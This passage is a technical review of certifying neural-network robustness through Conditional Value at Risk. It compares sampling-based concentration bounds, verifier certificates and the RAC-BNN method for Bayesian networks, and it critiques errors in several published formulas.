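| Standard | 94.85% | 89.82% | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| One random perturbation per image | 94.17% | 94.90% | 89.4% | 0.05% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 92.56% | 83.2% | 33.45% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 98.01% | 82.2% | 49.46% |

Over all images, adversarial training no longer does best. The best method is to add one random perturbation to each training image, which beats CVaR training and took 3 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 61 for CVaR. The CVaR-trained network's partial resistance to PGD is misleading, because its accuracy fell to zero under the Carlini and Wagner attack.

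In a newer method, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang and colleagues do the opposite of CVaR by training on adversarial examples but giving the most extreme ones less weight. They report consistent gains against random noise. The case for CVaR as a training objective is therefore weak. This does not weaken the case for certifying CVaR, because a certificate applies to the finished network regardless of how it was trained.

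### Certifying the worst perturbation of each image

To cover attackers, let H(x) be the largest failure score that any allowed perturbation of image x can produce. A sound verifier computes a number u(x) that is never below H(x). Because CVaR is coherent, higher scores never give a lower CVaR, so

CVaR of H over images ≤ CVaR of u over images

The engineer draws n images independently, runs the verifier on each, and uses the n values of u to compute an upper bound on the CVaR of u that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The same bound holds for the CVaR of H. It also holds for the CVaR of the score under any random noise within the allowed range, including noise that depends on the image, because no allowed perturbation can raise the score above H.

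An attack cannot replace the verifier, but it can show how loose the verifier is. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, PGD succeeded on 12% of inputs for one network and 10% for another at a radius of 0.1, while the verifiers left at most 12% uncertified. Together, these results determine the true share of vulnerable inputs to within two percentage points.

The verifier must also return a number. If it reports only "safe" or "not proved", the score has two values and CVaR equals the share of unproved images divided by α. Verifiers that branch usually stop once they prove that H is below 0, so the engineer must let them run longer to get a tighter bound. If a verifier runs out of time, its best bound so far is still valid.

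This approach is sound, but current networks limit its use. In the 2026 contest results for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, nearly two thirds of the test images had no proof that H is below 0. At α = 0.05, the tail would consist entirely of such images, so the bound on CVaR could not be negative. A negative bound is realistic only where the share of uncertified images is small compared with α, as it can be for simpler tasks or smaller radii.

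Published guarantees come close to this combination but do not reach it. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality to turn certificates for single examples into a guarantee for a whole population. With 1,000 examples and a failure probability of 5%, the method subtracts about 4.3 percentage points from the certified share. It counts certified examples without accounting for the size of their margins.

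*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the share of images on which an attack succeeds is below a limit. The method searches for the attack settings, such as the number and size of steps, that make the evidence for safety weakest. Feng and colleagues applied it to nine image classifiers with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a limit of 10% and a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a model safe. A model passes if even the worst settings succeed on no more than about 80 of the 1,000 images. Larger models generally did better, and vision transformers did better than ResNets, an older type of network. The guarantee covers only the named attack, so a stronger one could succeed more often. *PROSAC* scores each image only as right or wrong, so taking the CVaR would add nothing.

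Other certificates have a graded score but no tail. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) bounds the average loss under every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the data distribution. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) also bounds a worst-case average loss. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) certifies a risk-averse quantity against an attacker who alters what an agent observes. It uses exponential utility, which gives bad outcomes extra weight but has no tail fraction. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida,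 2025) combines verification with CVaR itself, for inputs whose mean and covariance are known but whose full distribution is not.

### Random weights and averaged predictions

A Bayesian network raises the question of whether to average over the weights before or after computing the score. Let h(x, θ) be the score for image x when the network has weights θ, and let h̄(x) be the score of the averaged prediction, which uses each class's mean probability over the posterior. Then

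CVaR of h̄ over images ≤ CVaR of h over images and weights together

As with the average of two classifiers, h̄(x) is at most the mean of h(x, θ) over the weights. The CVaR over images of that mean is at most the joint CVaR, because any permitted reweighting of the images is also a permitted reweighting of the pairs of image and weights. A certified upper bound on the joint CVaR is therefore also an upper bound on the averaged classifier's CVaR.

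Averaging the error over the random choice of model before computing CVaR can make the result much lower, as an example from Zhai and colleagues shows. Five models are each right on 90% of the examples, and no two are wrong on the same example. A system picks one of them at random for each decision. If the error on each example is first averaged over the models, it is never above 0.2, and CVaR(0.1) is 0.2, compared with 1 for any one of the models alone. But the system still gets one decision in ten wrong, and if each pair of example and model counts as a case, CVaR(0.1) is 1 again.

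If the failure score is the margin and each model puts all its probability on one class, the joint CVaR(0.1) is +1, the worst possible value. The averaged prediction always gives the true class a probability of at least 0.8, so its CVaR(0.1) is −0.6. The joint figure is right for a system that picks a single model at random for each decision, but an engineer who used it for a system that averages all five would reject a classifier that makes no errors.

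Real systems average over a limited number of weight draws. The inequality still holds if the system makes fresh draws for each image, even if only one or two. It can fail if an engineer draws a few sets of weights once and reuses them for every image, because those sets may be unusually bad. In that case the engineer should certify the fixed group of networks directly, with only the images and their perturbations varying.

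## Turning samples into a certified upper bound

The failure score and the source of randomness an engineer chooses determine a network's CVaR, but computing it exactly would require the score of every possible case. The engineer can instead draw n cases independently, record their scores, and compute a bound that lies at or above the true CVaR with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound consists of an estimate and a correction that allows for the chance that the sample makes the network look better than it is.

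### The empirical estimate

The usual estimate is the CVaR of the empirical distribution, which is the average of the highest αn scores. The minimum formula gives the same result with a sample average in place of the mean:

Ĉ(α) = min over t of { t + Σ (hᵢ − t)+ / (αn) }

This estimate is too low on average. For any fixed t, the expression in braces has the right mean, but the estimate uses the t that makes it smallest for the sample drawn. The bias can be large when few scores fall in the tail. With n = 10 and α = 0.1, the estimate is the highest of ten scores. For network B, which scores +0.9 in 5% of cases and −0.95 in the rest, 60% of sets of ten contain no failure and give an estimate of −0.95. The estimates average −0.21, whereas the true CVaR is −0.025.

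With n = 10,000 the bias is negligible, but random error remains. The number of failures in the sample has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 22, and each additional failure raises the estimate by 0.00185. About 27% of samples therefore give a positive estimate, although the true value is negative.

The calculations for B below use n = 10,000, δ = 0.05, α = 0.1 and scores between a = −1 and b = 1. They assume a sample with exactly 500 failures, so that the estimate equals the true value of −0.025 and only the size of the correction matters.

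### A band around the distribution function

Let F(z) be the true share of cases that score at most z, and F̂(z) the share in the sample. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits the gap between them. With probability at least 1 − δ,

F̂(z) − F(z) ≤ ε for every z at once, where ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

The true share of cases above any score z is then at most ε larger than the share in the sample. The worst distribution that satisfies this condition is the empirical distribution with a share ε of the probability moved from the lowest scores to b, the highest possible score. Its CVaR is at least as high as the true CVaR, because it puts at least as much probability above every score as the true distribution does.

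The worst fraction α of this distribution consists of a share ε at b and the worst α − ε of the sample. Averaging the two parts gives the bound

CVaR(α) ≤ (1 − ε/α) × Ĉ(α − ε) + (ε/α) × b

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019) derived this bound in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* as a sum over the gaps between sorted scores. Pariente and Indelman proved that the more readable form above is equivalent. The inequality requires δ to be at most 0.5, which *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) reasonably calls a mild restriction.

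For network B, ε is 0.01224. The tail contains 1,000 samples, and the bound replaces the mildest 122.4 of them with imaginary samples at +1. This leaves 500 failures at +0.9 and 377.6 correct cases at −0.95, so the bound is

(122.4 × 1 + 500 × 0.9 + 377.6 × (−0.95)) / 1,000 = 0.214

The bound is positive, so 10,000 samples do not certify that B's CVaR is negative. Network A, which always scores −0.8575, gets a bound of −0.63 from the same number of samples and would pass with only 703.

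If α is no larger than ε, the imaginary samples fill the whole tail and the bound is b, whatever the sample contains. The bound is therefore informative only if n exceeds ln(1/δ)/(2α²). A negative bound requires four times as many samples, even if every observed score is −1, because real samples must then fill half of the tail. The table gives these minimum sample sizes for δ = 0.05.

| Tail fraction α | Samples for a bound below 1 | Samples for a bound below 0, if every score is −1 |
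|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | 600 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 2,397 |
| 0.01 | 14,979 | 59,915 |
| 0.001 | about 1.5 million | about 6 million |

The same band also yields a lower bound. The engineer removes a share ε from the top of the sample and extends the tail downwards by the same amount. At α = 0.1 the lower bound for B is −0.25, so the engineer cannot tell from this sample whether B passes. At α = 0.05 it is +0.45, so the engineer can reject B with 95% confidence. When the lower bound is above zero, drawing more samples in the hope of a certificate is almost certainly pointless.

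Because the band covers the whole distribution function, it bounds CVaR at every tail fraction simultaneously. An engineer can therefore choose α after seeing the scores, which most other bounds do not permit. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses this property in a verification tool that simulates a system many times and reports bounds on quantiles and CVaR without having to divide the failure probability among them.

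### Brown's inequality

The first published bound of this kind came from Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*. For scores between a and b with a continuous distribution, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

CVaR(α) ≤ Ĉ(α) + (b − a) × √(5 ln(3/δ) / (αn))

The correction grows as 1/√α when the tail shrinks, whereas the ratio ε/α in the band bound grows as 1/α. The slower growth is expected from averaging, since the tail contains αn samples and the error of an average of m samples shrinks as 1/√m. The band bound grows faster because the DKW band is equally wide everywhere, even though the share of samples beyond a high threshold fluctuates less than the share beyond the median. For n = 10,000, the standard deviation of this share is 0.003 at a threshold that 10% of cases exceed, compared with 0.005 at the median.

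For network B the correction is 2 × √(5 × 4.094/1,000) = 0.286, and the bound is 0.261. However, the inequality does not apply to B, because Brown's proof requires a continuous distribution and B's scores take only two values. Adding a random amount between 0 and 0.001 to each score meets this condition. The new score is never below the old one, so a bound on its CVaR also holds for the original. This raises the bound by about 0.001.

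At δ = 0.05, the band bound is at least as tight as Brown's for tail fractions above about 0.073. For smaller tails, the comparison depends on the scores, because the band's correction is small when the tail is close to b, while Brown's is the same wherever the scores lie. For B at α = 0.05, the band gives 0.924, while Brown's formula gives 1.30, which is higher than any possible score. In their experiments, Thomas and Learned-Miller found their upper bound significantly tighter than Brown's in most cases.

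### Wasserstein distance

Another approach bounds the Wasserstein distance between the empirical and true distributions, then converts it into a bound on the error in estimated CVaR. *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (Prashanth and Bhat, 2019) applies this approach to CVaR and several other risk measures.

The conversion requires a score that does not change too abruptly. Suppose that moving an input by a distance d changes h by at most L × d; the smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of the score. Let P and Q be two distributions of inputs at Wasserstein distance W. For any threshold t, the quantity t + (h − t)+/α changes by at most (L/α) × d when the input moves by d. Turning Q into P by the cheapest route moves probability an average distance of W, so

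t + E_P[(h − t)+]/α ≤ t + E_Q[(h − t)+]/α + (L/α) × W

The left side is always at least the CVaR under P. When the threshold t minimises the right side, the first two terms on that side add up to the CVaR under Q. The CVaR under P therefore exceeds the CVaR under Q by at most (L/α) × W, and swapping P and Q gives the same bound in the other direction.

To apply this to samples, the engineer can treat the scores themselves as the inputs, which makes L equal to 1. In one dimension the Wasserstein distance is the area between the two distribution functions:

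W = ∫ |F̂(s) − F(s)| ds, from a to b

At any fixed s, F̂(s) is the share of n independent cases that score at most s. Its standard deviation is at most 1/(2√n), so the average area is at most (b − a)/(2√n). Replacing one sample changes F̂ by 1/n over a stretch no longer than b − a, and hence changes the area by at most (b − a)/n. McDiarmid's inequality limits how far a quantity can exceed its mean if no single sample has much influence on it. Here it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

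W ≤ (b − a) × [ 1/(2√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) ]

For network B, the distance is at most 2 × (0.005 + 0.01224) = 0.0345. Dividing by α = 0.1 gives a correction of 0.345, which makes the bound 0.320. The last column of the table assumes that the share of failures in the sample stays at 5% as the sample grows.

| Method | Correction | Bound on B's CVaR(0.1) | Samples for a negative bound |
|---|---|---|---|
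| DKW band | 0.239 | +0.214 | about 911,000 |
| Brown | 0.286 | +0.261 | about 1.3 million |
| Wasserstein | 0.345 | +0.320 | about 1.9 million |

For a score known to lie between a and b, the Wasserstein bound is never tighter than the band bound. The band replaces a share ε/α of the tail with b, and each replaced score was at least a, so its correction is at most (ε/α) × (b − a). The Wasserstein correction includes that same amount plus (b − a)/(2α√n). However, the Wasserstein bound also extends to scores without limits and can compare two different distributions.

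When W is estimated from samples, it should be measured between scores, not images. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, an empirical distribution approaches the true one extremely slowly, and a network's Lipschitz constant can be large.

### Samples, confidence and tighter bounds

All three corrections shrink exactly or almost exactly as 1/√n, so halving them takes about four times as many samples. Higher confidence requires comparatively few extra samples because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 raises ε by 75% and B's band bound from 0.21 to 0.39, and about three times as many samples would offset this. The tail fraction α has a much larger effect, since reducing it to a tenth while keeping ε/α constant takes a hundred times as many samples.

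*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) offers a comparison that helps separate the unavoidable part of B's correction from the part due to loose inequalities. Its method replaces every score below the estimated VaR with the VaR, computes the standard deviation of the resulting numbers, and divides it by α√n to estimate the standard error of Ĉ(α). A normal approximation then gives an upper bound. For B the standard error is 0.040 and the bound is +0.041, far below 0.214 but still positive. About 70,000 samples would be enough for a negative bound with this method, compared with 911,000 for the band.

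The normal approximation, however, is guaranteed only in the limit of infinitely many samples. It is least reliable when the tail contains few samples or when the worst failures are so rare that none appear in the sample. Chen and colleagues describe the DKW approach as conservative, but a conservative bound is preferable to an error of unknown size when a certificate must hold at a stated sample size.

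A compromise is to use a band that narrows towards the ends of the distribution. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) uses one based on the Berk–Jones statistic, which measures the most statistically significant deviation between sample and distribution rather than the largest. This band is valid for finite samples and uses the information in extreme tails better.

### Reducing CVaR to a mean

*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) uses the dual form of CVaR, which expresses it as the largest mean that weights between 0 and 1/α can produce. If w denotes the weights that achieve this maximum, the random variable w × h has a mean exactly equal to the CVaR, so standard inequalities for means apply.

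The engineer can't compute w, because it depends on the unknown true VaR, but the proof doesn't require computing it. The weights average 1 over the true distribution and never exceed 1/α, so their average over a large sample is close to 1. Ĉ(α) is the largest weighted average of the sampled values of h for weights that have the same cap and average exactly 1, so the sample mean of w × h can be only slightly higher than Ĉ(α). The remaining error is the usual difference between the true mean of w × h and its sample mean.

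The result applies to scores between 0 and 1, so the engineer first replaces h with (h + 1)/2. Let C be the true CVaR on this scale and Ĉ the estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

C ≤ Ĉ + √(2.4 × C × K) + C × η

K = ln(2/δ) / (αn), η = √(2K) + K/3

If 3K is larger than the first square root, 3K replaces it. C appears on both sides of the inequality, which is quadratic in √C and easy to solve.

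The value of η here has √(2K) where the published value has √(K/2). The published value is too small for the step in which the weights must average close to 1. With n = 10,000, α = 0.1 and a failure probability of 5% for that step alone, the published formula implies that the number of samples from the true worst tenth of cases exceeds 1,000 by more than 4% at most 5% of the time. This actually happens about 9% of the time. Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the variance of the weights, gives the larger value used here.

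For network B, the bound is 0.23, close to the 0.21 obtained from the band. The method does much better on a good network with a small tail fraction, because the first correction is proportional to √C and the second to C. The table shows the bounds for network A, again with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The figures for Brown's inequality assume slightly smoothed scores.

| Tail fraction α | DKW band | Brown | Wasserstein | Mhammedi and colleagues |
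|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.63 | −0.57 | −0.51 | −0.77 |
| 0.05 | −0.40 | −0.45 | −0.17 | −0.72 |
| 0.02 | +0.28 | −0.22 | +0.87 | −0.58 |
| 0.01 | +1 | +0.05 | +1 | −0.31 |

At α = 0.01, only the bound of Mhammedi and colleagues certifies the network. For an engineer who can choose only one method, a band is a good choice when the tail fraction is moderate or α is not yet fixed. The reduction to a mean needs far fewer samples when the tail fraction is small and the network is expected to come close to failing only rarely. Computing several bounds and keeping the lowest increases the chance of a false result, because each bound has its own chance of being false.

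### Scores without a known limit

The highest possible score b must be known in advance, and the highest score in the sample cannot replace it. If a network fails on average once in 5,000 cases, a sample of 10,000 contains no failures with probability 13.5%. The network's failures add 20 to CVaR(0.1) if each scores 10,000, and 2,000 if each scores a million. A sample with no failures looks the same either way, so no finite bound computed from the sample alone can hold with 95% confidence.

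Thomas and Learned-Miller originally stated that their upper bound did not depend on b. Thomas (2020) corrected this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, which states that the bound depends on b but not on the lowest possible score a. Brown's inequality requires both a and b.

Whether the upper bound is finite also depends on which tail is averaged. In one of Budde and colleagues' examples, a simulated quantity that is never negative but has no known upper limit had a sample mean of 12.90 after 1,000 runs. The 95% interval for the mean ran from 11.82 to infinity. The interval for the average of the lowest 30% ran only from 7.28 to 9.21, because very high values do not enter that average. A failure score has its worst cases at the high end, so the upper bound on their average is infinite unless the score has a known upper limit.

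The margin between class probabilities avoids the problem because it cannot exceed 1, but the margin between logits has no such limit. If all inputs lie in a known box, a worst-case verifier can compute a valid b for the whole box, though that bound may be very loose. The engineer can also cap the score at a value chosen beforehand, but the certificate then bounds the CVaR of the capped score, not of the original.

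Without a limit on the scores, the engineer must assume something about how quickly extreme scores become rare. The most common assumption is that the scores are sub-Gaussian, meaning their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with a stated spread σ. Sub-exponential scores may have somewhat heavier tails. Under the sub-Gaussian assumption, the main correction of Mhammedi and colleagues is proportional to σ/(α√n). They conjecture that the dependence on α could improve to 1/√α, as it does for bounded scores.

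Some published inequalities for unbounded scores cannot serve as certificates. Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk*, limit the probability that the estimate is too high, which gives a lower bound on CVaR, but a safety certificate has to cover the risk that the estimate is too low. Their inequality also contains constants that depend on the unknown density of the scores near VaR. Prashanth and Bhat cover both directions but do not give explicit constants, so their result shows how fast the error shrinks but not a number that an engineer could certify.

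For heavier tails, *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) assumes that some moment of the scores (the mean of a power of their size) is bounded. It truncates large scores before computing the estimate so that a few extreme samples cannot dominate it. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) uses a similar moment condition and truncation argument for models trained on data with heavy-tailed losses.

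A sample cannot confirm any of these assumptions, because they concern scores more extreme than those observed. If the assumed σ is too small, the certificate is invalid, and the error may not be visible in the data. A bounded score is therefore better when it measures what the engineer cares about.

### Networks chosen on the same data

The bounds so far apply to a network that the engineer fixed before drawing the samples. If the engineer trains many networks and keeps the one with the lowest Ĉ(α) on those samples, that low estimate may be partly due to chance, and the network's true CVaR may exceed the bound with probability greater than δ.

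PAC-Bayesian bounds, the main subject of Mhammedi and colleagues' work, address this problem. The engineer chooses a prior distribution over networks before seeing the data and may then use the data to choose any other distribution, called the posterior, which need not be the posterior of a Bayesian neural network. The correction depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the posterior differs from the prior. The bound holds for all posteriors simultaneously, so it is valid however the engineer chooses one.

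For losses between 0 and 1, Mhammedi and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the average CVaR of the networks in the posterior is at most

Ĉ + √(5.4 × Ĉ × M) + 2ηĈ + 5.4 × M

M = [KL + ln(N/δ)] / (αn)

Here N is log₂(n/α) rounded up, and η is a small term that shrinks as n grows. Ĉ is the empirical CVaR of the loss after averaging over the posterior. The largest correction is proportional to √Ĉ, so it is small for networks that perform well on the data.

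As stated, however, the theorem is false, because it bounds an average of separate CVaRs by the CVaR of an averaged loss, which can be much lower. The five models of Zhai and colleagues are a counterexample, because each has a CVaR(0.1) of 1, while their averaged loss has a CVaR(0.1) of only 0.2. If the prior and the posterior both give the five models equal weight, the KL divergence is zero. With a million examples and a total failure probability of 5%, the formula then gives an upper bound of about 0.21 for a quantity that equals 1. The proof wrongly uses the same weights w for every network, although each network has its own worst cases.

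A weaker bound that Mhammedi and colleagues mention for comparison does not have this flaw. It takes the average of the networks' separate CVaRs on both sides:

average CVaR ≤ average Ĉ + √([KL + ln(n/δ)] / (αn)), up to constant factors

For the five models the right side is slightly above 1, as it should be. The correction in this bound does not shrink with Ĉ, and dividing by αn makes the bound looser for small tails. With n = 10,000 and α = 0.05, a KL divergence of 500 adds 1 to the bound, which is the entire range of the loss. The simpler solution is to reserve samples that play no part in training or selection, and to compute the certificate on them only after choosing the network.

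## Certifying Bayesian neural networks by sampling

RAC-BNN (risk-averse certification of Bayesian neural networks) is a program by Zhang and colleagues that computes certified bounds on CVaR for networks with random weights. It samples inputs from a given distribution, such as random rotations of an image, and weights from the posterior, then runs the network on them. It encloses the resulting outputs in a polytope, which shows roughly where the network's outputs lie, and computes an interval that contains the true CVaR with a stated confidence. Both steps need only the outputs, so the method works with any architecture and any posterior the engineer can sample from.

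### A polygon around the outputs

Zhang and colleagues plot each output of an image classifier as a point in a plane. The point's coordinates are the probability of the true class and the highest probability of any wrong class. The line where the two probabilities are equal separates correct answers from errors.

The engineer chooses L directions before sampling. For each direction v, the program finds the sampled point that lies furthest out and draws a line through it at a right angle to v. The area inside all L lines is the polygon, or in more than two dimensions a polytope:

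Polytope = { y : vᵢ · y ≤ θᵢ for i = 1, …, L }, where θᵢ is the largest vᵢ · y among the samples

The polygon contains every sampled output, but new outputs can fall outside it. Scenario optimisation, a theory of how well constraints fitted to random samples hold for new cases, limits how often this happens. With confidence 1 − δ, at most a share p of the output distribution lies outside if the number of independent samples N satisfies

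N ≥ (1/p) × e/(e − 1) × (ln(1/δ) + n + L)

Here n is the dimension of the outputs and e is about 2.718. Zhang and colleagues use 16 directions in the plane, with p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05. The formula gives 20 × 1.582 × (2.996 + 2 + 16) = 664.3, so they need 665 samples.

The guarantee limits the share of outputs outside the polygon, but not their distance from it. Suppose the whole polygon lies on the correct side of the line. The error probability is then at most 5%, with 95% confidence, but every one of those errors could have the worst possible score of +1, and CVaR(0.05) would then also be +1. For larger tails the polygon gives a weak bound. If no point inside it has a score above m, then for α of at least 0.05

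CVaR(α) ≤ (0.05/α) × 1 + (1 − 0.05/α) × m

At α = 0.25 this is 0.2 + 0.8m, which is negative only if m is below −0.25. In the first version, Zhang and colleagues call the polytope a "sound approximation" of the output set. In the abstract of the revised version, accepted for the December 2025 SETTA conference, they changed this to "probabilistically sound approximation", which is more accurate.

The polygon can also make the network look worse than it is. The polygon has no gaps, so if most outputs are confidently right and a single one is confidently wrong, it covers everything in between. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how likely the outputs in each part are, so they compute CVaR.

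An engineer who cares only about the failure score doesn't need a polygon or the 600 or so extra samples it requires. The highest of 59 independent scores gives the same guarantee, because the chance that all 59 miss the worst 5% of cases is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%.

### The interval and its sample sizes

For the interval, the program computes the score of each output and takes the CVaR of the empirical distribution. It then adds and subtracts a margin H, which comes from a bound on the Wasserstein distance between the sampled and true distributions, divided by α. The user chooses H in advance, and the program draws as many samples as that margin requires. Zhang and colleagues list these sizes for 95% confidence:

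| Task | Margin H | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2,520 | 9,835 | 38,844 |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 9,835 | 38,844 | 154,379 |
| Kin8nm | 0.1 | 17,648 | 69,923 | 278,354 |
| Kin8nm | 0.05 | 69,923 | 278,354 | 1,110,733 |

Halving either the margin or the tail fraction α roughly quadruples the number of samples, and raising the confidence to 99% increases it by about half. The largest sample size in the full list is 1,706,025. The smallest tail fraction that Zhang and colleagues tried was a quarter. If the number of samples kept growing at the same rate for smaller tails, a margin of 0.1 on MNIST would take about 960,000 samples for α = 0.05 and about 24 million for α = 0.01.

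Kin8nm, a regression dataset about a robot arm with eight links, needs seven times as many samples as MNIST because its scores cover a wider range. The MNIST score is a margin between class probabilities, which lies between −1 and 1, a range of 2. The Kin8nm sample sizes imply a range of about 5.4, but Zhang and colleagues do not explain where this figure comes from. They assume that all outputs lie in a bounded set, but a regression network with Gaussian weights has no largest possible output. They note that a user can make the assumption true by mapping the outputs into a prescribed set. If the 5.4 is only the spread of the observed outputs, the guarantee for Kin8nm does not hold.

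### Results on regression tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested RAC-BNN on three regression tasks. Two used networks trained on noisy samples of a sine curve, one network with a single input and the other with two. The score for both sine tasks was 1 − y, where y is the network's output. In the single-input task, they disturbed the input by up to 0.01 around π/2, where the sine is 1. On the third task, Kin8nm, they disturbed all eight inputs by up to 0.01 and used the absolute error as the score. The table gives the estimates at 95% confidence, each with a margin of 0.1.

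| Task | Average (α = 1) | Worst half (α = 0.5) | Worst quarter (α = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, one input | 0.074 | 0.146 | 0.147 |
| Sine, two inputs | 0.081 | 0.173 | 0.268 |
| Kin8nm | 0.080 | 0.088 | 0.097 |

The margins are too wide relative to these errors. Even for the sine with two inputs, the interval for the average reaches up to 0.181 and the interval for the worst quarter starts at 0.168, so the intervals alone do not show that the tail is worse than the average. Zhang and colleagues call the nearly constant Kin8nm figures the ideal form of risk-averse robustness. The estimates support this, but the certificate allows the worst quarter to be more than twice as bad as the estimated average.

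The score 1 − y is also a poor choice because it rewards overshooting. An output of 1.3 is wrong by 0.3 but scores −0.3, which is better than the 0 an exact answer gets. Networks that sometimes overshoot therefore look better on average than they are. The absolute error, which Zhang and colleagues used for Kin8nm, does not have this flaw.

### Results on image classifiers

The image tests used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The noise changed each pixel by up to 0.1 in both datasets. Zhang and colleagues rotated the digits by up to 45 degrees and the clothes by up to 15, and used contrast factors of 0.5 and 0.9. All estimates again have a margin of 0.1.

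| Dataset and disturbance | Average | Worst half | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noise | −0.999 | −0.999 | −0.999 |
| MNIST, rotation | −0.998 | −0.998 | −0.997 |
| MNIST, contrast | −0.997 | −0.993 | −0.986 |
| Fashion-MNIST, noise | −0.191 | +0.443 | +0.885 |
| Fashion-MNIST, rotation | −0.119 | +0.525 | +0.964 |
| Fashion-MNIST, contrast | −0.152 | +0.562 | +0.849 |

On Fashion-MNIST, an average certificate would pass the network under all three disturbances, because the intervals for the average lie entirely below zero. The CVaRs for the worst half and the worst quarter are clearly positive. No score exceeds 1 and correct answers score below 0, so the share of errors in a tail is at least as large as its CVaR. Under noise, the lower end of the interval for the worst quarter is 0.785, so at least 78.5% of that quarter must be errors, or 19.6% of all cases. The same calculation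 gives at least 21.6% for rotation and 18.7% for contrast. For contrast, the worst half gives a higher minimum of 23.1%, because at least 46.2% of that half must be errors.

A direct estimate of the error probability would have exposed this network too, but CVaR also measures how severe the errors are. A value of 0.885 over the worst quarter means that in many of these cases the network was nearly certain of the wrong class. The experiments demonstrate the advantage of CVaR over the mean, but Zhang and colleagues did not include a network for which CVaR and the error probability would lead to different decisions.

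Zhang and colleagues say that they follow the decision robustness of Wicker and colleagues, which concerns the prediction averaged over the posterior, but their score treats each draw of weights as a separate decision. An upper bound on this joint CVaR also covers the averaged prediction, so the good MNIST results apply to it too. The bad Fashion-MNIST results apply only to a system that uses one randomly drawn network for each decision, because different draws may be wrong on different images and their average may still be right.

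On MNIST, contrast changes produce the largest difference between the average and the tail, but the difference is small and mostly follows from arithmetic. If every case outside the worst quarter scored −1, an average of −0.997 would mean an average of −0.988 in the worst quarter, close to the reported −0.986. The distance from −1 could come from slightly reduced confidence in many cases or from confident errors in about 0.2% of them. A 25% tail is too large to distinguish the two. With a 0.1% tail, confident errors would give a CVaR near +1.

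The rotation result for MNIST is hard to reconcile with the plots in the same work, which show the cluster of errors at scores of about 0.25 to 0.75. Zhang and colleagues also conclude from their polygon that the network is vulnerable to rotation. If the estimate of −0.997 is accurate, at most 0.06% of all cases can score 0.25 or more, which is less than one point among 665. The plots and the table probably come from different images, networks or rotation ranges. The score formula contains a single true class, which suggests that each certificate concerns disturbed versions of one image, but Zhang and colleagues do not say how many test images they used.

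### A lemma outside its range

The margin H depends on a lemma that Zhang and colleagues take from Boskos, Cortés and Martínez (2021), in *High-Confidence Data-Driven Ambiguity Sets for Time-Varying Linear Systems*, a work on estimating the state of a system from noisy measurements. It limits the Wasserstein distance W between the empirical and true distributions of n-dimensional data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

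W ≤ ρ × [ C* × N^(−1/n) + √n × √(2 ln(1/δ)) × N^(−1/2) ]

C* = √n × 2^((n−2)/2) × [ 1/(1 − 2^(1−n/2)) + 2 ]

where ρ is the diameter of the set of possible values. The term with C* limits the average distance, and the other term allows for an unlucky sample.

Boskos and colleagues prove the formula only when the dimension n is more than twice the order of the Wasserstein distance. The order here is 1, so the data must have at least three dimensions. A failure score has only one, so the proof does not cover it. At n = 2 the fraction in C* has a zero denominator, and at n = 1 the constant is −0.29, although an average distance cannot be negative.

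The published sample sizes do not come from this negative value. They follow if the fraction has the opposite sign, which makes C* equal to 3.12. For MNIST, with a range of 2,

- at α = 1 and N = 2,520, the margin is 2 × (3.12/2,520 + 2.448/√2,520) = 0.100
- at α = 0.25 and N = 38,844, it is 8 × (3.12/38,844 + 2.448/√38,844) = 0.100

Changing the sign does not fix the lemma. In one dimension the average distance usually shrinks as 1/√N, but a term of 3.12/N shrinks much faster. If scores of −1 and +1 are equally likely, the average distance at N = 2,520 is about 0.016, but the altered term allows only 0.0025.

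Boskos and colleagues mention that lower dimensions can be validly covered by treating the data as points in a higher-dimensional space, but this loosens the bound. In three dimensions, a margin of 0.1 at α = 1 would then take about 20 million samples instead of 2,520. Applying the lemma to all ten class probabilities is also valid, but would require more than 10³³ samples.

Zhang and colleagues also print a general formula for N that does not match their own table. It is

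N = [ L₀ρ × (C* + √n × √(2 ln(1/δ))) / (αH) ]ⁿ

where L₀ is the Lipschitz constant of the score. At n = 1 it gives about 43 samples for the first MNIST entry, where the table has 2,520. The formula treats N^(−1/2) as if it were no larger than N^(−1/n), which is true from two dimensions upwards but false in one. Their text accordingly describes N as inversely proportional to H and to α, while the sizes in the table grow with the square. The table is right. An engineer who trusted the formula and drew 43 samples could certify a margin of about 0.41, not 0.1.

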